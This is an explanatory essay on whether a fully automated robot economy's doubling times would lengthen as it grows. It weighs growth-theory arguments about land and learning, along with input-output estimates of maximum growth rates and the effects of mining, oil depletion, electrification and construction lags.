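# Do robot economies grow more slowly as they get bigger? The evidence on doubling times

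## The question and the rival claims

In a robot economy, machines do all the production, including making more machines. Nobody has built one. Factories today use many robots, but people still install and repair them, decide what they should make, and build the factories. Some researchers think that artificial intelligence able to do the whole range of human jobs could take over this work by operating robot arms, self-driving excavators, cranes and other machinery. Output could then go straight into more machinery. The industrial explosion is the hypothesis that such an economy would grow many times faster than any economy so far.

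*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes an array of factories that each make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Only the array as a whole can reproduce itself, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

The case for very fast growth starts from what limits growth now. Production needs land and natural resources, workers, and capital, which is the stock of machines, robots, buildings, power plants and other equipment. If a country adds machines while its workforce stays the same size, each new machine adds less output than the one before, because fewer people are free to run it. Economists call this diminishing returns. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, notes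 that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, since extra factories would have nobody to staff them.

In a robot economy, factories can make workers. Binder gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour and earns back its price in about six weeks. Robots then become another form of capital, and a fairly cheap one, so the workforce can grow as fast as the factories do.

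Economists who doubt the forecasts accept this step. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, write that nothing in standard growth theory rules out an economy that doubles every year, because automation replaces labour with capital and so removes a bottleneck. Trammell and Korinek, who model automation, conclude that automating production alone would raise the growth rate dramatically, even if machines did none of the research. Much of the disagreement is about land and ore, which cannot be manufactured.

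### Growth rates and doubling times

The growth rate is the continuous rate at which the economy is expanding at a given moment, as a fraction of its size per year. The doubling time is how long the robot economy's productive capacity takes to double. It equals about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate.

A robot economy that starts with 100 factories and grows at a rate of 0.69 per year has 200 after one year, 400 after two and 1,600 after four. At 0.35 per year, it doubles every two years and has only 400 after four. A rich country's economy that grows at 0.02 per year takes about 35 years to double.

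Small differences in the growth rate compound into very large differences in size, so Moll and Imas advise thinking about the level first and the rate afterwards. By their arithmetic, a country that grows 4.7% a year is twice as rich after 15 years. At 16.6% a year it is ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30.

### Dearer inputs, a one-time slowdown and lengthening doublings

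People arguing about whether the doubling time would stay constant often confuse three claims: that some inputs would become more expensive, that growth would slow down once, and that each doubling would take longer than the last.

Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit. Miners tend to dig the richer and more accessible ore first, so the marginal tonne of a metal can cost much more than the average tonne mined so far. The effect on doubling times also depends on how much of the cost of new capacity comes from mining. If mining makes up 2% of that cost, ore becoming twice as expensive raises the total by 2%. In an economy that reinvests everything, and whose doubling time is therefore proportional to the cost of new capacity, this would lengthen a one-year doubling time by about a week.

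The effect on growth depends on how far the ore price rises. If it triples and then stops rising because builders switch to an abundant substitute, the total bill ends up 4% higher and each later doubling takes about two weeks longer than before. If ore costs instead double each time the economy doubles, mining costs start small but eventually exceed all other costs. After five doublings of the economy, the next takes about 19 months. After six, it takes 27, and the time keeps rising unless other costs fall fast enough to compensate.

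A one-time slowdown can be either a late start followed by growth at full speed or a single drop to a slower but steady pace. The first occurs in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026), where outside investors seed a small robot sector and the amount they invest moves its path up or down without changing its long-run growth rate. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026) shows the second with a simple one-sector model. A fixed construction lag, the time between committing materials to new capital and that capital starting to produce, lowers the growth rate to a new constant value, so the economy still doubles at regular but longer intervals.

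Progressive lengthening differs because the doubling time depends on the economy's size. The table shows five imaginary robot economies over ten doublings, which multiply capacity about a thousandfold.

| Pattern | First doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| Late start: five years lost, then constant | 1 year | 1 year | 15 years |
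| One step down: two years per doubling from the fourth onwards | 1 year | 2 years | 17 years |
| Progressive lengthening: each doubling takes 25% longer than the last | 1 year | 7.5 years | 33 years |
| Progressive shortening: each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | 1 year | 7 weeks | 4.5 years |

By its tenth doubling, the economy whose doubling times lengthen is growing at about 0.09 per year, which is very fast by present standards but no longer an explosion. The economies that start late or slow down once are still growing at 0.69 and 0.35 per year, respectively. A sound objection to the industrial explosion may therefore belong in the second or third row, where it changes the date but leaves most of the hypothesis intact.

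### The rival claims

Davidson and Hadshar expect the first doubling to take about a year and later ones to take less. The one-year figure assumes today's physical technology, run by cheap and abundant AI. They estimate it in two rough ways. One compares the value that factories add each year with the value of their capital, and the other calculates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction. Both methods have wide margins of error, and in one passage Davidson and Hadshar put the initial doubling time at "a few years".

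Growth speeds up because producers get better at making robots as they make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar judge that the growth rate of the robot stock would itself double after every one to five doublings of that stock. If it took three doublings, and the first took a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into six years. Something would obviously prevent this, and they take days or weeks as the shortest doubling time, by analogy with fruit flies and rats. They also acknowledge that if some other kind of capital, such as factories or infrastructure, gets cheaper more slowly than robots do, it could hold back the rest.

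Binder makes a more conservative calculation. He assumes that, apart from the automation itself, technology stays at the methods American industry used in 2017, and asks how fast such an economy could reproduce its own capital. He finds that it would double roughly every year, or every 1.2 years in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) once he allows for costlier mining and for lags. The pace stays constant because the methods do not change. This doesn't contradict Davidson and Hadshar's forecast, since Binder expects this assumption to stop holding within a few doublings. He thinks oil is the one natural resource that would truly run short. An economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would, he thinks, double closer to every two years than every one at today's costs, which is a step down in the table's terms.

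A forum user who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, because the calculation gives the maximum growth rate for an economy that directs its output to growth, and people may use that output for other things.

The critics hold different positions. Some point to things machines cannot make. In Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), an economist observes that AI will not create more land or natural resources, so scarcity and geography would still govern energy and physical goods. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) take seriously the possibility of growth about ten times faster than today's, but they include production bottlenecks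 among the nine counterarguments they weigh.

*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, published by the American think tank FAI, makes a more theoretical criticism. Steady doubling requires output to rise in exact proportion to the inputs that people can accumulate. If output rises slightly less than that, diminishing returns eventually set in and growth slows; if it rises slightly more, growth accelerates without limit. On this view, a constant doubling time is a knife-edge case, and forecasts that assume one prove little. The objection doesn't by itself give a reason to expect growth to slow rather than accelerate. But unlike many of the better-known objections, it is an argument for progressively longer doubling times.

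Delay is the most common of those. A participant in the Asterisk debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expects 10 to 20 years between the first humanoid robot that can really replace a person and the hundred-millionth or billionth. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, from the research institute Epoch AI, finds that robot production now doubles about every three years and cannot grow much faster until new factories open. Both points concern the start of growth. Binder replies that slow adoption would postpone an explosion without preventing one. Judging by these two sources alone, he is right, though a long enough delay would matter a great deal to people living through it.

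Moll and Imas object that growth above 10% a year in the next 10 to 15 years would require several conditions to hold at once, from fast automation across the whole economy to the absence of any scarce physical input. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, and have bet that American growth per head will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. Their claim is about GDP, whereas Binder measures physical output and declines to convert it into GDP because an industrial explosion would drastically change the prices needed for the conversion. Both could be right for a while, because a robot sector that began at a thousandth of the economy's size and doubled every year would take ten years to match what the rest of the economy produces today.

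### A ceiling that both sides accept

Nobody in this debate thinks growth on Earth can continue forever. Davidson and Hadshar write that limited matter and energy would eventually force the number of robots to grow more slowly, at least until machines could gather resources beyond Earth. But they doubt that these limits would slow growth early on, and argue that shortages have never capped GDP growth because people found substitutes, used less or improved mining. A reader replied in the comments on their note that for most of human history, the population was at the limit of what the land could feed.

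They suppose that robots could use 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, about 550 times the roughly 18 terawatts of power the world uses now. That leaves room for about nine doublings. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026) puts the output of solar panels on all the world's land at about 6,000 terawatts, which would allow between eight and nine doublings. At one doubling a year, growth would reach either limit in less than a decade.

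The dispute is over what happens during those eight or nine doublings. Growth could follow an S-curve, which starts out exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. In the textbook version of that curve, the growth rate is still 90% of its initial value when the economy reaches a tenth of the ceiling, so an economy with nine doublings ahead of it would complete five or six of them at close to its initial rate. If costs instead climbed steadily from the outset, every doubling would be slower than the one before. Both paths end at a ceiling, so knowing that a ceiling exists does not help to tell them apart.

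### Why the evidence is indirect

Researchers have no robot economy to observe, so they reason from substitutes, each of which differs from a robot economy in some way that matters. Davidson and Hadshar cite solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, all of which have doubled about every two years at some point. Those industries were small enough to bid steel, electricity and skilled people away from everyone else, which an economy made up entirely of robots and their factories could not do.

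Growth theory can show which assumptions make doubling times longer or shorter, but not which assumptions are true. Input-output calculations, like Binder's, use government tables of what each industry buys from every other, so they describe real production methods at their present scale. Physics sets limits that no ingenuity can remove, such as the time a power plant needs to produce the energy used to build it, but an actual economy may run into other limits long before it reaches these.

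The historical record bears more directly on whether growth gets harder as an economy gets bigger. Long series of metal prices and ore grades show how well improvements in technology have offset depletion so far, and surveys of land and sites show how quickly quality drops once the best sites are taken. Unit cost statistics measure how much producers gain from experience and from scale. Other data cover two things that work against these gains, the increasing research effort each further improvement takes and the last few tasks that resist automation.

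Size also brings problems of coordination, transport and congestion, which ore surveys don't measure. The nearest evidence comes from large cities and industrial regions, big organisations and, more recently, teams of AI agents that work together. Sudden surges in demand for electricity, freight or chips show what happens when buyers want far more than suppliers planned for, although most surges pass before suppliers can add capacity. Histories of whole industries cover longer periods, and growth eventually slows in nearly all industries. The cause is hard to identify, but it matters because an industry can stop growing when its customers have enough of what it makes, and a robot economy that builds mainly for itself might not reach that limit until much later.

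## Growth theory: when doublings lengthen and when they shorten

In growth theory, the doubling time of a robot economy depends on two opposing effects. The fixed supply of land, ore and sunlight slows growth as the economy expands, while ever cheaper machines speed it up. A few lines of algebra show which effect is stronger.

### The drag from land

Suppose that output, Y, depends on the stock of capital, K, which includes the robots, and on a fixed supply of natural resources, W, or "land" for short. The Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard textbook formula, combines them like this:

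Y = A × K^(1−β) × W^β

A is the state of technology, and β is the percentage by which output rises when land increases by 1%. If landowners charge competitive rents, β is also their share of all income, so researchers can measure it.

If the economy turns all its output into new capital, and nothing wears out, capital grows by Y each year. Its growth rate is therefore Y divided by K:

growth rate = A × W^β × K^(−β)

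Only K changes, so each doubling of capital multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β). If β is 0.05, the growth rate falls by 3.4% with each doubling and is 29% lower after ten. An economy whose first doubling took a year would need 11.7 years for its first ten doublings, instead of 10, and about 17 months for its eleventh.

Wear changes this only a little. If capital grows at a gross rate of 0.75 per year and replacing worn-out machines takes 0.06 per year, net growth starts at 0.69 and falls by 32% over ten doublings. It would reach zero when replacement absorbs all output, after about 73 doublings, but there is only enough sunlight for eight or nine. β would have to be about 0.32 for each doubling to take 25% longer than the last, as in the steepest case in the previous section's table.

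The figure of 0.05 comes from the share of world income that goes to the owners of natural resources. In *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, Eden and Kuruc (2024) found that this share is less than 5%, counting fossil fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture as natural resources. The share has shown no trend for half a century, although the world's population doubled in that time.

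This count may understate β for a robot economy because it leaves out the land under cities and factories. A robot economy would also use more metal than today's economy, which consists largely of services. In the fastest-growing mix of industries that Binder calculates, primary metals have about 11 times their present share of output.

### Learning against land

Producers may also learn to make capital at lower cost. If the cost of a unit halves every n doublings, the same output buys 2^(1/n) times as much new capital after each doubling. Learning and land together multiply the growth rate by 2^(1/n − β) per doubling, so doubling times lengthen only if β exceeds 1/n.

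With β at 0.05, limited land would make doublings lengthen only if costs took more than 20 doublings to halve. Davidson and Hadshar expect costs to halve in one to five doublings. The table gives the length of the tenth doubling in an economy whose first doubling takes a year.

| Cost of capital halves every | β = 0.05 | β = 0.20 | β = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 16 months | 3.5 years | 8 years |
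| 20 doublings | 12 months | 2.5 years | 5.9 years |
| 10 doublings | 9 months | 1.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 5 doublings | 5 months | 1 year | 2.3 years |
| 3 doublings | 2 months | 5 months | 1 year |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that nothing would constrain the industrial feedback loop until natural resources became scarce. Land is a drag on growth from the first doubling, but if β is 0.05, ordinary learning outweighs it.

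The doubling time stays exactly constant only if β equals 1/n, the knife-edge condition that FAI's essay objects to. But over ten doublings, a small gap between the two changes the doubling time fairly little. If 1/n is 0.05 above or below β, the tenth doubling still takes between 9 and 16 months.

Erdil and Besiroglu reached the same inequality in 2023 by another route. In their model, research spending improves technology, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. They took their estimate of how much harder from 2020 work by Nicholas Bloom and other economists. Growth accelerates if doubling every input that people can accumulate raises output by at least 60%, an exponent of 0.68. That leaves up to 0.32 for land, which matches the rule above when costs halve about every three doublings. They thought the real exponent was probably well above 0.68. Their conclusion assumes that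 research grows with the economy, so it depends on automating research as well as production.

Technology may also improve over time regardless of how much the economy produces. Trammell and Korinek analyse this case in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023; published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026). If production doesn't need land, steady improvement makes a robot economy's growth accelerate. If it does, growth settles at a constant rate equal to the yearly rate of improvement divided by β. If technology improves by 1% a year and β is 0.05, the economy grows by 20% a year and doubles every three and a half years. In today's economy, where labour is a bottleneck, the same improvement supports growth of about 1.5% a year.

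So doubling times would eventually stop lengthening, but this makes little difference to an economy that already doubles every year. It gains 1% from a year's improvement and loses 3.4% to limited land, so each doubling takes about 2.5% longer than the one before.

### When nothing can replace land

The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes that producers can always use more capital to make do with less land per unit of output, and that land's share of income never changes. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily producers can replace land with capital, and in the Cobb-Douglas case it equals one. When it is above one, capital replaces land so readily that land's share shrinks as capital accumulates. When it is below one, capital is a poor substitute for land, and the scarcer of the two takes a growing share.

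Here the algebra gives a harsher result. Start with land's share at 5%, multiply capital a thousandfold while land stays the same, and leave learning out:

| Elasticity of substitution | Land's share after ten doublings of capital | Fall in the growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 9% |
| 1 | 5% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 23% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 98% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the time capital takes to double lengthens slowly at first. If the first doubling takes a year, the third takes under 15 months, the fifth about two years, the eighth ten years and the tenth 37 years. Output can never exceed 20 times its starting level, however much capital the economy builds.

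Learning delays this lengthening but does not prevent it. The rule for when doublings lengthen still holds, with land's current share in place of β. If costs halve every three doublings, growth accelerates until land's share reaches a third. At an elasticity of 0.5, that takes a little over three doublings, and each later doubling takes longer than the last. Someone who observed only the first three might reasonably expect growth to keep accelerating.

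The evidence on the elasticity is thin and comes from particular industries. *Land and Infinite Debt Rollover* (2025), a theoretical paper on government debt, cites estimates above one for land in real-estate production and evidence that agriculture's share of GDP falls as countries develop. Builders can put up taller buildings where land is expensive, but solar panels can't be stacked because the upper ones would shade the lower ones. Agriculture's falling share is also ambiguous evidence, because people spend a smaller part of their income on food as they get richer, whether or not capital replaces land.

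Eden and Kuruc's flat 5% resource share is the broadest evidence against a low elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0.5, one doubling of the other inputs would have nearly doubled the share, to 9.5%. Either substitution was easier than that, or better technology kept increasing the supply of usable resources. Easy substitution would keep the share flat however fast a robot economy grew, but if technology was responsible, it would have to increase usable resources as much in a year or so as it has over decades.

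Trammell and Korinek choose the middle case, an elasticity of one. They accept that an irreplaceable fixed input would eventually stop growth, with its share rising towards 100%, but they think such a limit is far off. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. The rare-earth metals in electronics occur at low concentrations throughout the crust, so machines with enough energy could keep extracting them.

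### When one kind of capital stays expensive

A shortage can also arise within capital if robots become cheap much faster than buildings, power lines or tunnels do, which Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge could happen.

Suppose machines make up 80% of the cost of new capacity and structures the other 20%, and that every unit of capacity needs both in fixed amounts. Machine costs halve every three doublings, while the cost of structures never falls. After nine doublings, machines cost an eighth of what they did at the start, and a unit of capacity costs 30% of what it did. Growth is then 3.3 times as fast as at the start. It would be eight times as fast if structures had become cheaper at the same rate as machines. Growth can never exceed five times its starting rate, because structures would still cost 20% of the original total even if machines were free.

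The part of the cost that learning doesn't reduce slows the acceleration. It never lengthens doubling times by itself, but it does in combination with land. Learning works only on the rest of the cost, which shrinks. If structures start at half the cost and β is 0.05, doubling times shorten for the first seven or eight doublings and then begin to lengthen. A related pattern is Baumol's cost disease, in which industries with slow productivity growth take up an ever larger share of the economy.

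A rise in an input's cost slows growth in proportion to that input's weight in production. When Binder assumes that oil and gas extraction is 20 times as capital-intensive, the growth rate drops from 0.79 to 0.23 per year. The same change to copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining lowers it only to 0.75.

### Robots and solar panels that make each other

Most growth models of automation leave out the energy that robots use. Derek Lemoine, an economist at the University of Arizona, includes it in *Climbing the Energy Ladder* (2025), a paper for the American Economic Association's 2026 conference. Lemoine compares economies that run on different energy sources and asks which could grow without any technical progress.

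In an economy that burns wood and crops, land limits the harvest, so output per head falls as the population grows unless technology improves fast enough to offset it. With coal, output per head can hold steady because more miners and equipment can always open more mines. Solar panels are different because factories make them, and the energy they produce can be used to make more panels.

In Lemoine's last model, robots and energy make both solar panels and more robots. If either robots or panels grew faster, the shortage of the other would slow them down, so the two stocks grow at the same rate. This growth requires panels to be productive enough to pass a threshold, which is lower if robots are good at building robots and wear out slowly. Above the threshold, both stocks double at regular intervals indefinitely, without any improvement in technology.

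This is the strongest theoretical case for a constant doubling time, because it has robots building their own power supply. But the result depends on leaving out land. Lemoine acknowledges that panels take up space, but thinks good sites are so plentiful that scarcity might matter little for a long time. But if the economy doubled every year, the world's land would run out within a decade. If land were an input to panels with an exponent of β, the drag derived above would return.

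Growth that feeds on its own energy can also be slow. In Lemoine's simulation of a related economy, energy replaces labour and capital in panel factories but people still make the final goods, and output per head grows by only 0.2–0.3% a year. The robot version also keeps human labour in the rest of the economy, so its output grows more slowly than its stock of robots and panels. A full robot economy would not be slowed in this way.

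### Can a robot economy buy its way out?

A critic raised the general objection in a comment on Davidson and Hadshar's Forethought note. Factories need energy and raw materials, which in turn require land and capital. The critic argued that once robots make labour cheap, land and capital become expensive because production needs all three together, and calculations of how fast robots could copy themselves stop mattering. Labour was the cheap and abundant input in Europe for most of the past thousand years, so the critic thought a return to that state would not be extraordinary.

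Korinek makes a similar comparison in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an article for the National Bureau of Economic Research. Before industrialisation, land was the bottleneck and labour was reproducible, as it would be again in a robot economy.

That history doesn't clearly favour the critic. Growth seems to have accelerated over thousands of years as the population rose. Erdil and Besiroglu regard this as evidence that new ideas more than offset the shortage of land or, in the terms used above, that 1/n was larger than β even when most people farmed. They acknowledge that the earliest data are poor.

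Davidson replied that the estimate of a one-year doubling already includes the cost of resources, since some of the output it counts can be newly mined material. If materials become scarce, the economy can put more of its robots into mining. Long lead times mean that more mines have to be under construction at once, but Davidson thinks they do not cap the growth rate. In another thread, Davidson conceded that raw materials are probably complements to other inputs, with an elasticity of substitution below one, but expected that extra output could buy more of them.

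The argument therefore depends on whether the supply is really fixed. Suppose materials begin at 5% of the cost of new capacity and nothing can replace them, but mines can always produce more at a higher price. If the cost per tonne rises by 20% with each doubling of the economy, then after ten doublings new capacity costs 26% more and the economy takes 26% longer to double. If it rises by 50%, a doubling takes nearly four times as long. Both slowdowns are much smaller than the one caused by a truly fixed input, which lengthened the doubling time to 37 years at an elasticity of 0.5. Davidson's answer works well for metals, which miners can extract from poorer rock, but less well for land area and sunlight, which no amount of spending on Earth will increase.

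The critic's point about capital is weaker. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest model, the interest rate equals the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. High interest rates are then another sign of fast growth. They make long construction projects expensive, but they don't make each doubling slower than the last. Expensive land does slow growth. If it were lengthening the doublings, rents would rise and returns on capital would fall.

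Another commenter tried to estimate the odds of such a bottleneck from history alone. The world economy has grown by four or five orders of magnitude in the past 10,000 years, so running out of resources during the next tenfold expansion would be surprising. Running out within the next thousandfold expansion, or ten doublings, would be less likely than not, but not very surprising.

Erdil and Besiroglu initially put the chance that some new bottleneck would appear before growth became ten times faster at 40%. They lowered that estimate, partly because people have built on only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and judged it unlikely that fixed inputs would prevent growth of 30% a year. Growth at that rate doubles output in about two and a half years, so an economy whose doublings had lengthened from one year to two would still be growing faster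 than that.

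## Input-output calculations of the fastest possible growth

Growth theory takes the starting growth rate as given. To estimate that rate and how much each scarce input matters, researchers use input-output tables, which record what every industry in a country buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Carl Christ's *A Review of Input-Output Analysis* describes a table with one row and one column per sector, in which each cell shows the goods and services that flowed between two sectors over some period.

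Dividing an industry's purchases by its output gives the inputs it uses per dollar of output, such as the electricity, ore and machining needed to make aluminium. Other tables record the buildings and equipment each industry holds and how fast they wear out. These data are enough to calculate the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest growth an economy can sustain with given methods if it reinvests all its output.

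### A two-sector example

Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, and each machine contains two tonnes of steel. A workshop needs half a machine's worth of equipment to build one machine a year, and a mill needs a quarter of a machine's worth to make one tonne of steel a year. Building one machine a year therefore takes one machine's worth of equipment, half in the workshop and half in the mill.

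A stock of 1,000 machines can then build 1,000 more in a year. If a tenth of the stock wears out each year, 100 of the new machines are replacements and 900 are additions. The growth rate is 0.9 per year and the economy doubles about every nine months. As a formula:

growth rate = 1 ÷ (capital tied up per unit of new capital made each year) − rate of wear

The economy reaches this speed only if half its machines are in steel mills. With 800 machines in workshops and 200 in mills, the mills make 800 tonnes of steel, enough for 400 new machines. After replacements, only 300 of these add to the total, so growth starts at 0.3. New machines have to go to the mills until half of all machines are there and the two sectors can grow at the same rate. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)*, an online economics lecture, calls this balanced growth.

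If the ore gets worse and steel takes twice as much equipment per tonne, building one machine per year requires 1.5 machines. The growth rate drops to 0.57 per year, and a doubling takes 15 months. If steel took 20 times as much equipment, the economy couldn't replace its machines as fast as they wore out.

Two assumptions limit what this kind of calculation can show. QuantEcon's model requires the economy to produce every good it uses up, so it leaves out land. The recipes are also fixed, so doubling all the inputs always doubles the output. An economy with a million factories therefore grows at the same rate as one with a thousand, unless the analyst changes a recipe.

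### The American economy in 398 industries

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder ran this calculation on 398 American industries. He added roads, waterworks and public power plants to the private capital in the official tables, which raised the total from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. He then replaced the workers in the calculation with robots and servers. A $30,000 robot body running around the clock does the physical work of about four full-time employees, and a server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, does the cognitive work of about 130.

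The result depends heavily on how many hours a week the plants run. Binder's preferred benchmark, "emergency" utilisation, assumes every plant is staffed day and night, as in a war, with realistic stops for maintenance. The table adds his assumptions one at a time.

| Assumptions, added in turn | Growth rate at today's hours | Growth rate at emergency hours | Doubling time at emergency hours |
|---|---|---|---|
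| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing at cost | 0.56 | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and fuel twice as capital-intensive | 0.51 | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 14 months |

Longer hours speed up growth by about a third, but an economy can make that gain only once.

At $30,000 each, the cost of robots has little effect on the growth rate. Binder later wrote that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect the growth rate much, but this is inconsistent with his own earlier figures. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and the work took ten times as much computing, growth at emergency hours would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and a doubling would take 18 months.

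Humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the tenfold case is plausible. The AI company Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that today's robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. Binder assumes much more capable AI and production on the scale of the car industry. If robots stayed expensive despite these changes, every doubling would take longer by the same amount.

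### When mines and wells need more capital

Binder's calculation of growth when extraction gets harder bears most directly on whether growth slows with size. He multiplies the capital that mines and wells need per unit of output and recalculates the growth rate, at emergency hours and before adding lags. Doubling times are in brackets.

| Capital needed per unit of output | All mining and fuels | Oil and gas only | Copper, nickel, lead and zinc only | Iron, gold, silver and other ores only |
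|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.79 (11 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 0.79 (11 months) |
| 2 times | 0.70 (12 months) | 0.73 (11 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 0.78 (11 months) |
| 5 times | 0.50 (17 months) | 0.58 (14 months) | 0.78 (11 months) | 0.75 (11 months) |
| 10 times | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.41 (20 months) | 0.77 (11 months) | 0.71 (12 months) |
| 20 times | 0.17 (50 months) | 0.23 (36 months) | 0.75 (11 months) | 0.64 (13 months) |

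Oil and gas cause most of the fall, because they hold far more capital than any other kind of mining. Binder argues that large cost increases in mining do little to slow growth because mining is about 1% of output. His table supports this for metals but not for oil and gas.

The formula from the two-sector example reproduces the "all mining and fuels" column to within 0.01. It does so if equipment wears out at 10% a year and mines and wells start with 12% of the capital that growth requires, about three-quarters of it in oil and gas. With k as the multiplier:

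growth rate = 0.89 ÷ (1 + 0.12 × (k − 1)) − 0.10

Each row of the table holds k fixed, but the formula also shows what happens if k rises as the economy grows. If k rises by 20% with each doubling of the economy, a doubling takes 11 months at the start and about 19 months after ten doublings. If k itself doubles each time, the economy grows at 0.09 per year after five doublings, and growth almost stops after six.

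Binder expects k to rise slowly for metals. He estimates from records of falling ore grades that it would reach 2 to 3 for copper, nickel, lead and zinc over the first several doublings, and about 1.5 for iron. These increases would lower the growth rate by 0.02 and add about eight days to a doubling.

People burn most of the oil they extract, whereas nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use. Binder estimates that the world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil, roughly half of what is recoverable, and that about 500 billion went into building today's capital stock. Building the same amount again would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including fuel for transport and other uses, and would roughly double the capital needed per barrel. With current technology, an economy five times today's size would need more oil than remains. Factories can make liquid fuel from coal or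 gas, but Binder's fixed recipes leave this out.

### Replacing fuel with electricity

On these estimates, a robot economy would have to find a substitute for oil within its first two or three doublings. Binder models this by replacing all fossil fuel purchases with a third as much energy as electricity, since electric motors waste less than engines. He then supposes that a single technology supplies the whole grid. The growth rates again assume emergency hours and no lags, with doubling times in brackets. The comparable rate for the fossil-fuelled economy is 0.79 (11 months).

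| Source of all electricity | At 2023 costs | At projected 2030 costs | At projected 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.68 (12 months) | 0.74 (11 months) |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.37 (22 months) | 0.45 (18 months) | 0.49 (17 months) |
| Wind | 0.57 (15 months) | 0.65 (13 months) | 0.67 (12 months) |
| Nuclear | 0.48 (17 months) | 0.50 (17 months) | 0.51 (16 months) |

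The figures for solar with batteries are optimistic because four hours of storage is not enough to supply a grid through the night. The rates for solar alone and wind alone leave out storage.

The electric cases also show a limit to how much oil and gas depletion can slow growth. An economy free to choose would switch to electricity once oil and gas became roughly six to eight times as capital-intensive as now, because electricity would then support faster growth. Growth would slow as fuel became more capital-intensive, then stop slowing after the switch. Solar panels and reactors are made in factories, so in the recipes the thousandth power plant takes no more to build than the first, although good sites are limited. The energy needed to build a panel sets a separate limit, which the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates.

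This also casts doubt on Binder's main estimate of a 14-month doubling. He lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70 to account for poorer ore and the move away from fossil fuels, but his explicit model of that move gives 0.45 to 0.50. Adding the same lags brings the solar case to about 0.40, or a doubling every 21 months. That agrees with his later remark that an electrified economy would double closer to every two years than every one.

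### Waiting for new capital

A lag makes growth slower because the capital that comes into use today had to be paid for by a smaller economy. Suppose each unit of capital produces *a* units of new capital a year, and the new capital starts working after L years. An economy growing at rate g was smaller L years ago by a factor of e^(−gL), so:

g = a × e^(−gL)

With *a* at 0.79 and a lag of six months, g is 0.59. An economy growing at that rate was about three-quarters of its present size six months ago, and three-quarters of 0.79 is 0.59. The table gives doubling times for that economy and for one whose capital is twice as productive.

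| Lag | Doubling time if *a* = 0.79 | Doubling time if *a* = 1.58 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 months | 5 months |
| 3 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 6 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| 1 year | 17 months | 11 months |
| 2 years | 22 months | 15 months |

Doubling the productivity of capital doubles the growth rate if there is no lag, but raises it by only 44% with a two-year lag. Lags therefore reduce both the growth an economy gains from fast learning and the growth it loses when depletion lowers *a*. They would make doubling times lengthen only if projects took longer to finish as the economy grew.

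Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. Materials arrive throughout construction, so the average lag between delivery and completion is about half the construction time. Binder's six-month lag for structures therefore corresponds to a year of construction. With a two-year lag for structures, growth would still be 0.49 at emergency hours, before allowing for costlier mining.

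The third part of the series sets each industry's lag to the time needed to make its product, excluding time spent in a queue. A large power transformer takes about three months to build, although buyers now wait years for one. Some steps have physical minimum times. Concrete has to harden, and an advanced chip spends about 90 days in production. Excluding queues makes sense for an economy that already has enough transformer plants, but much less sense for one in the middle of a boom. Critics doubt that chipmaking in particular could keep up.

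### A slow first doubling

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. Today's economy has plenty of shops, offices and hospitals, but machinery makes up 1.1% of its output, compared with 17% in that mix.

In the second part of the series, Binder divides the American economy into 71 sectors and looks for the quickest route from one mix to the other while people go on consuming as much as they do now. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the essential sectors because they are already large and need a lot of capital. Binder therefore uses them to measure the economy's size. The table shows how long each doubling of utilities takes after full automation, before accounting for lags.

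| | First doubling | Second | Third | Eventual pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's operating hours | 4.3 years | 1.9 years | 1.5 years | 1.3 years |
| Emergency hours | 2.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years | 1 year |

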